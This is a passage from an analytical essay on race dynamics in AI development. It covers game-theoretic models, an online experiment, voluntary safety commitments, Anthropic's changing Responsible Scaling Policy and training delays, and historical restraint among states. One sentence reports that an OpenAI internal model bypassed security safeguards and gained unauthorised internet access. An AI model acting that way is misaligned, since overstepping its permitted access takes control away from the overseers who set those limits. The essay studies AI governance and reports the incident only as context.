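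Retaliation becomes a bad idea once journalists or inspectors expose unsafe work often enough. A safe developer gains when an unsafe rival is exposed, but a developer that has copied the rival risks exposure itself. In the table, unconditional safety overtakes conditional safety at an exposure rate of about 18%. With Han and colleagues' own formulas, the crossover is at about 39%, because of the missing setback risk. If an exposed developer also loses its income in later rounds, Han and colleagues find that the results for a distant prize match those with certain exposure. When the prize is near, the longer penalty makes no difference.

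### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in their version of the race, in which the leader at the end takes a single prize of 100 points. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to act as a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, worth one step, and unsafe development, worth 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. As in the basic model, the risk of a setback, which meant losing everything, rose in proportion to a player's share of unsafe rounds. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and only a winner or joint winner could have a setback. Players could see each other's progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last choice.

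The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance: that people would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's choice among gambles in a separate task would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants made the unsafe choice 56% of the time at both risk levels. Many people were taking a bad bet at 90%, where two players who are always unsafe can expect 6.8 points each and two who are always safe can expect 59.

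The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that many participants started with unsafe development and then followed their rival. This group chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the groups took part at different times and differed in composition. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels were not statistically significant.

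The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised the log-odds of being unsafe next by 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest regression. That would raise a 50% chance of being unsafe to 65%. The coefficient is larger, at 0.83 to 0.86, in regressions without interactions between the variables. People who started unsafe also tended to be unsafe later, though that link is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

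The effect of being ahead or behind depends on what the player has just done. If both players were safe in the last round, each step ahead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048), and each step behind raised them by the same amount. If the player had just been unsafe, the effect reversed (interaction +0.466, p = 0.011). Adding up the coefficients gives the following estimates.

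| Choices in the last round | Change in log-odds per step ahead | Change in odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| both safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| both unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

The paper's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development therefore applies mainly to pairs of players that have just acted safely. When the model leaves out the interaction terms, a player's position has no clear effect, and the estimate leans slightly towards players who are ahead being less safe. This may be partly because players who habitually cut corners get ahead by doing so.

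The evidence for copying is also weaker in the regression the researchers planned in advance (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). That regression gives every pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, which probably absorbs some of the influence partners had on each other earlier in the race. Still, copying a partner's last move is common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, so it would be surprising if people never did it here.

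The experiment differs greatly from competition between AI companies. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. The prize was worth £2, and the extra income from one unsafe round was worth less than 3p. The average age was 28, and 44% of the players were South African and 11% Polish. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. It suggests that some people take unsafe options in response to others even when the risk is a poor bet, and a company's directors might do the same.

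### Starting unsafe and then copying

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an imitation model with four strategies. Three are familiar: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. The fourth, confusingly named "conditionally antisocial safe", starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When imitation is strong, the winners are as follows.

| Maximum setback risk | Strategy that prevails | Usual behaviour |
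|---|---|---|
| 10% | always unsafe | unsafe |
| 60% | start unsafe, then copy | unsafe |
| 90% | conditionally safe | safe |

The change of strategy at 60% makes little practical difference. Two players who start unsafe and copy each other stay unsafe for the whole race.

Unconditional safety is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can start unsafe, gain half a step and then play safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this rival has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, whereas two always-safe players get 59 each. A conditionally safe player is much harder to exploit in this way because it responds to the first unsafe round.

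Conditional safety wins at 90% risk because only developers that win the race can suffer a setback. Against an always-unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player falls half a step behind and never wins, so it avoids that risk even though it cuts corners in every round but the first. It keeps 16.6 points over nine rounds, while two always-unsafe players facing each other expect 6.8 each. A real company that trails its rival can have a disaster too. If the loser also ran the risk of a setback, the 16.6 points would shrink to 3.3, and conditionally safe players would need to make up about 7% of an otherwise unsafe population before they could spread. That threshold is still low, but a lone careful developer could no longer start the spread.

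The model also fits the experiment only with a lot of noise. With strong imitation, it predicts almost no unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, but participants were unsafe more than half the time. In the best-fitting version, players try a random strategy 5% of the time and respond so weakly to payoffs that they adopt a strategy that earns 50 points more than their own only 62% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people were using these four strategies.

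### Promising safety before the race

An agreement made in advance can protect a careful developer from being exploited in the first round. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such agreements to the race with a near prize. Before the race starts, two developers can promise each other to act safely in every round. Promising may slightly reduce a developer's payoff, and the agreement takes effect only if both developers make it. The population can contain five strategies.

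| Strategy | Makes the promise | If there is an agreement | If there is none | Pays to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| punisher | yes | safe | unsafe | yes |
| promise-keeper | yes | safe | unsafe | no |
| cheat | yes | unsafe | unsafe | no |
| independent safe | no | – | safe | no |
| independent unsafe | no | – | unsafe | no |

Punishment slows down both the cheat and the developer that punishes it. In one version, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher can overtake. In another, the cheat's speed still falls to 0.5, but the punisher's falls to 0. Promise-keepers leave the punishing to others, and cheats reappear when punishment slows the punisher too much relative to its effect on the cheat.

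As the setback risk rises, the most common strategy changes from independent unsafe to punisher and then to independent safe. Punishers do best in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if all were safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with a system that punishes all unsafe work, whether or not the developer promised to be safe. Commitments do better in two situations. When the risk of a setback is low, punishing everybody severely, with little loss to the punisher, makes developers act safely even though they would gain more by taking the risk. With commitments, a developer can avoid punishment by openly declining to promise. When the setback risk is 0.6, developers that punish everybody have to be safe with every rival, and they lose to unsafe ones if punishing them takes too much from the punisher. With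 commitments, they are safe only with developers that have made the same promise, so a rival that refuses gains nothing from their restraint. The results are similar if a public institution does the punishing, though a weaker penalty achieves less in the dilemma zone.

The advantage at low risks depends on counting only what developers earn. If their setbacks also hurt customers or bystanders, the freedom to decline the promise is a loophole, and blanket regulation may do better because it also binds developers that would never volunteer. The model also covers only two developers at a time. If five companies are racing for one prize, any of them can block a promise that requires all five, and a promise among four leaves them exposed to the fifth. Someone must also be able to slow down a developer that breaks the promise. A contract with a large financial penalty might do this, as might a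 shared supplier of computing power that can cut off a customer.

### What one laboratory can promise alone

A laboratory without willing partners can still make promises alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month below about 1% and to reach every stage of development no more than 12 months late. The deadline represents the laboratory's lead, and is based on an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The model does not include the rival.

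Whether a laboratory can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so research must halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity he assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety. Development can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

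Gan proposes working only on safety at first and then repeating the full-speed development path. Computing power again doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The research productivity this plan requires is at most 21% above the bare minimum. At that level, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service and all the value of the first two years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety work is enough and the five-year loss is 4.1%.

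A company that served nobody for two years would struggle to survive while its rivals kept selling, so the harder version of this promise seems realistic only for a laboratory with very patient backers. Laboratories would have an incentive to break a looser promise to go slowly. In the three-laboratory race that Gan models elsewhere, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the summed monthly risks by at least 8.3 percentage points. At the pace of the common rule, another month lowers them by only 0.25 points, so each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. If just one kept to that pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research from 50% to 35%, far short of matching it. Each laboratory in this model chooses one pace for the entire period, so it can't make its restraint conditional on what the others do or respond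 when another breaks a promise.

### Delays, mistakes and a way back

Conditional caution works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing and respond before the resulting lead decides the outcome. The smaller the lead needed to win, the faster they must respond. In the experiment, any lead won the prize, so being exploited in a single round could be enough to lose. Gan estimates that a month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the main commercial prize by only 1.08. If one of two evenly matched laboratories gained a month's lead by cheating, the other's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 48%. A year's lead would reduce it to 29%. A careful company could probably still compete if it discovered a breach at the next quarterly audit, but probably not if it found out only when the rival released a finished product.

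Caution that depends on what rivals do also requires developers to expect further rounds of competition, because a company that believes the next model will decide the outcome expects no later chance to respond to a rival.

Even two well-meaning developers can get stuck if they simply copy each other. Suppose one is unsafe by accident. The other copies it in the next round, just as the first returns to safety, and they then take turns at being unsafe. A second accident can leave them both unsafe at once, and then they stay that way. If each choice has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, or of resulting from a misreading of the rival's last move, the share of unsafe choices after t rounds is

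(1 − 0.98^t)/2.

That is 9% after ten rounds, 32% after fifty and 43% after a hundred, although neither developer ever meant to start.

If each developer randomly forgives one in ten of a rival's unsafe rounds, the long-run share of unsafe choices falls from 50% to about 8.5%. If it forgives one in three, the share falls to about 3%. However, a rival that is always unsafe then faces no response in the forgiven rounds. This matters little in a long race for ordinary income, but when a single round decides a large prize, forgiving even one unsafe round is very risky.

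A real pause agreement could set explicit terms for resuming work. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They investigate and reduce the danger, then resume when they meet safety thresholds set in advance. Because a failed test triggers the pause and the thresholds determine when it ends, no developer has to guess whether a rival's behaviour was an accident.

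The legal risk of a joint pause under American competition law depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement between competitors for a court to object to. But that arrangement gives very little assurance to a developer that will pause only if its rivals do, since each of them remains free to continue.

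## What AI companies have done with their pause commitments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and most readers understood this to apply whether or not its rivals paused too. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

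On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed that commitment. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model anyway. The record covers only three years, but no other developer's handling of its own commitment is as well documented.

### A promise with an exit

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

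Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic gave this impression. But he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause was never a main goal when he helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He wanted them to make companies build safeguards in time, test practices that laws could later require, and create agreement about which capabilities were dangerous.

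In May 2025 Anthropic switched on ASL-3, a stronger set of protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy that includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this way without the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such frameworks by law.

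A cautious practice that began at one company spread through much of the industry, partly by imitation, but companies gave up fairly little by adopting the parts that spread. According to Karnofsky, no government has come close to requiring developers to pause under set conditions.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument for giving up its promise to pause was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened. It gave up the promise because it expected to lose by keeping it, whereas the imitators in the race models react only to actual results.

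The argument depends on two things nobody has measured: how far rivals would slow down if Anthropic did, and whether Anthropic's research and lobbying at the frontier reduce the danger more than its own models add to it.

Karnofsky expects little response from rivals. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity, and that the situation therefore doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma. If he means that these companies would rather race than have everyone pause, promises to match each other's restraint would achieve nothing. But he doesn't name the companies, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they would favour a pause that everyone joined.

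Some of the other reasons would apply even without competitors. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory trials finished. Karnofsky argues that if a company paused on such evidence, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

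A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place by itself. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judges that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky also says the promise created enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models hadn't crossed the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have forced the company to slow down or stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. Competition can weaken a promise in this way without anyone openly breaking it, because the company that decides whether the condition for stopping has been met also loses by stopping.

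On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of its policy's thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of changes to the policy that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it removed the threshold and the commitment to make a detailed safety case once a model crossed it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the threshold didn't require one.

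Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or it could have eventually used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible alarm, while a report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

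In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards an ambitious goal they can reach than towards one they can't. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds ways around the weapons filters at least as well as the outside hackers Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But this goal didn't require Anthropic to slow any development, so it is a poor test of whether non-binding goals survive competition.

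### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors.

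| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument | to match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
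| General upleveling | strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

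This promise applies only while Anthropic leads, so the company would be about as careful as its lead allowed, like the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With several companies close together at the frontier, it would also struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a comparable model.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single careless developer releases Anthropic from it. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose there are four competitors, and each has an 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe. If the chances are independent, all four can do so only 41% of the time.

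The appendix therefore contains no firm promise to delay when several companies are equally advanced and at least one of them can't show that it is safe. That is arguably the most likely situation, and the one in which competition most discourages caution. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had no such sentence. In April the company clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and it says this had always been true.

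Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The old arrangement was closer to conditional safety. If every company waits for evidence that the others have adopted stronger safeguards, none will be the first to adopt them.

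OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, worked more like Anthropic's old escape clause. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but it first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every other company followed this rule, their safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

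The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. It treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them. Google DeepMind's own adoption could depend on what the others did. All three companies had reserved the right to be less careful if their rivals were, but only OpenAI's rule required the company to remain more careful than the rival that had prompted the change.

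If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. These requirements make such a decision more visible and somewhat harder to take, though Anthropic still assesses its own risks.

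### The threshold and the delay

Anthropic reached its research threshold within nine months of the rewrite. In a filing for its stock market launch on 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company reported meeting the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A document published with its newest model a day earlier says the model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

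According to Karnofsky, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a similar line would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Under the new policy, Anthropic had to delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its close competitors could show that they were safe.

On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it would delay training its next frontier model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with both by then. Smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens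 in previous months. It had already held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic also delayed training, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down.

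Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. The six-week delay doesn't refute him, since it was short and the policy didn't require it. Based on Gan's estimate of what a head start is worth, a delay of that length would lower a lab's chance of winning the main commercial prize from 33% to 31% in an even race between three labs. A company can accept a reduction that small without its rivals' cooperation.

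### Customers, staff and investors

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence that caution attracts capital. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, which may have excited investors more than the delay did. A short postponement may also have reassured them that a much more powerful model was coming.

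The effect on customers is even less clear. Rojas suggests that a slower schedule could help OpenAI and Google in the market for business software, where customers plan around new releases. But every existing Claude model stayed on sale during the delay, and no figures show customers leaving. Karnofsky also describes customers who complain that the weapons filters block legitimate work, or who ask for exemptions. Anthropic nevertheless says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

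There is more evidence about staff, though much of it comes from Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do. If he is right, caution can spread by attracting scarce researchers, an effect the race models leave out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to candidates.

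Anthropic has also lost people who consider it too reckless. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026. One of them, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies.

The threat of losing cautious researchers gives a company a reason to slow down if they are hard to replace. But if it can replace them easily, it becomes less cautious with each resignation, even if its written policy stays the same.

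### Influence or selection

Amodei defends staying at the frontier with what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that when a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible, competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to match them. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the record justifies the strategy, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

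The spread of safety frameworks supports his theory, as does the more recent case of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of employees. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry. The best evidence for his theory would be an expensive practice that rivals adopted because Anthropic had, but neither example goes that far.

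Mowshowitz replies that a company that races for capability in order to lead on safety makes others compete on both. He thinks this is a poor tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for being first.

In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the broken pause commitment, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. In his essay later that month, Amodei agreed that the field must slow down but called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

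Critics can also read the same record as evidence that competition selects against caution. Anthropic flourished, but it gave up its most demanding promise less than nine months before reaching a threshold that might have triggered it.

However, competition was only one of Anthropic's reasons. Even if Anthropic had had no rivals, Karnofsky would have wanted to replace safeguards that no company could build. Separating these reasons would require comparing similar developers that face different amounts of competition, but the few frontier companies all compete with one another. Nobody has seen a developer keep such a promise despite heavy losses, so we can't measure how much market share it would have lost.

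Anthropic's success is no better evidence that caution helps a company compete, since luck could explain any one company's position. The record supports only the narrower conclusion that safeguards placing little burden on companies survived and spread, while a promise to stop did not last long enough to be tested. The delays of autumn 2026 suggest that companies may still slow down without such a promise, at least for a few weeks and under strong public pressure.

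### Attempts to change the contest

A joint slowdown would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, but even talking about one has led to a lawsuit. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption in November, most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

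The suit gives companies another reason to announce their delays separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A law would avoid the problem because it would bind all the companies without an agreement between them. Amodei proposes that developers should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly shows how much more caution the company would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also plans to publish a fuller policy on the pace of development by that date.

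The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, deals with oversight rather than the speed of AI development. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Credible audits could provide some of the evidence that Anthropic needs before its promise to match careful competitors applies, and would give companies less excuse for assuming the worst about each other. But all six companies are American, and Anthropic's promise refers to every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will. A Chinese developer close enough to the frontier, with safeguards that outsiders couldn't check, would be enough to keep the promise from taking effect.

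## Restraint among states

A government can make every company in its territory wait, but no authority can do the same to every government. A country that slows its own AI developers therefore depends on what other countries do, much as a careful company does when no law binds its rivals. States faced this problem long before AI, but the historical evidence covers thousands of years, while the dispute about AI concerns the next few years or decades.

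### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, a 1984 book about the history of civilisation, Schmookler imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. If all choose peace, all can live in peace. But if one tribe is strong and wants to expand, each of its neighbours faces one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the threatened society | One of Schmookler's examples |
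|---|---|---|
| Destruction | the aggressor kills or removes the people and takes their land | Athens killed the men of Melos and resettled the island |
| Absorption | the aggressor rules the people and remakes their society for its own purposes | Britain cleared the hills of Ceylon for estates worked by labourers from India |
| Withdrawal | the people escape to a remote place and leave their land behind | peoples of the Amazon retreated into the forest |
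| Imitation | the people defend themselves by adopting whatever made the aggressor strong | Japan industrialised after watching European powers divide up Asia |

In the first three cases the aggressor gains land or subjects, and in the fourth its methods spread to its victims. One aggressor is enough to start this process, because any tribe can force the others to seek power and none can secure peace alone. The parable is harsher than the Hawk-Dove game, because a tribe that retreats loses its home, while a Dove that retreats loses nothing and can try again.

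Schmookler qualifies the argument. The Romans found that conquered peoples resisted less if they could keep their customs. The Mongols conquered China but had to adopt Chinese methods of government to rule it, because their own institutions couldn't run a large farming society. Schmookler also describes the selection for power as indifferent to human welfare and as only one of the forces in history. Antibiotics and the idea of liberty, for example, can spread because people want them.

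### States that survived without expanding

Some states have avoided all four outcomes, at least in part. Switzerland has fought no foreign war since 1815. It imitated its neighbours by keeping a conscript army, but did not imitate their conquests. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened on its side and the United States sold it fighter planes. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following year.

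Schmookler's list leaves out the possibility of having a protector, as Costa Rica and Kuwait did. He could reply that the protectors had to be powerful, so power still decided the result, but the protected states didn't have to become like the countries that threatened them.

We can't learn how often restraint works from a list of survivors. Norway and Belgium were neutral too, and Germany occupied both in 1940. A fair test would compare the survival rate of all states that declined to expand, including those that no longer exist, with that of expansionist states, many of which also collapsed.

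Even evidence that restrained states can survive would apply only partly to AI. Switzerland could buy artillery and remain peaceful, but a country that copies its rival's hurried AI development has given up its caution, even if it never threatens anyone. The survival of cautious developers therefore depends on whether a country can develop AI more slowly than its rivals and still defend itself.

### War and cooperation at home

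War between states can favour restraint within them. Turchin, Currie and colleagues tested this idea in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013) by simulating the spread of large states across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE.

The simulation divided the map into squares 100 km wide. Each of the 2,647 squares with farming started as an independent state. Its community either had or lacked each of several cooperative institutions, such as a professional bureaucracy, a system of education or a religion that could unite different peoples. These institutions help a large state but burden the communities that maintain them, so communities lost them much more easily than they gained them. If a community had a 0.1% chance in each step of gaining an institution it lacked and a 2% chance of losing one it had, then without any other influence, fewer than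 5% of communities would have the institution in the long run.

War changes this. States attack their neighbours, and a state is more likely to win if it has more squares and more cooperative institutions per square. The winner annexes territory, and the people there may adopt its institutions, especially where military technology such as chariots and cavalry has made attacks more decisive. That technology spreads gradually from the edge of the Eurasian steppe. Mountains make both conquest and the adoption of institutions less likely.

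Turchin and colleagues compared the results with historical maps of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in how often each square belonged to a large state. When they left out the spread of military technology, it explained only 16%. The full model has 12 adjustable parameters, but it still explained about half the variation over a broad range of values, so the fit doesn't depend on precise tuning.

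The result is good evidence that the steppe mattered, but weaker evidence that war was the reason. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), a later statistical analysis by the same team, also links large societies to the steppe and to a long history of farming. But nearness to the steppe could have affected trade as well as cavalry, and war is the only form of competition in the simulation.

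Every state in the simulation is willing to attack, so the simulation can't show how a peaceful state would have fared. The restraint that spreads is between provinces of the same state, which make some sacrifice to cooperate and so help the state defeat its neighbours. Selection of this kind would favour both harmony at home and ruthlessness abroad in the same country.

Some AI safety rules resemble these institutions. A rule that makes models harder to steal or military systems less likely to misfire could strengthen a country against its rivals, even if individual companies find it burdensome. But when a rule delays a useful system to protect the whole world, rivals share the benefit while the country alone bears the delay, so Turchin and colleagues' mechanism gives no reason to expect the rule to last.

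### Three conditions that could stop the selection

Farming spread without anyone choosing it. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, and they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that, in the very long run, it is difficult to see how humanity could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defence.

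A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage to whoever uses them. One reason to expect such a government is that the largest human organisations have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers. Another is that very different countries already have similar rules on matters such as human cloning. One country might also outgrow the others and conquer them. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure is too high, because a country that started at 15% and increased its output relative to the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain would reach about 75%.

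No state has ever ruled the world. Several countries might accelerate together, and a much poorer country with nuclear weapons might still resist conquest. A world government could also break up, in which case most of the future would again be competitive. If it lasted, it might be a tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

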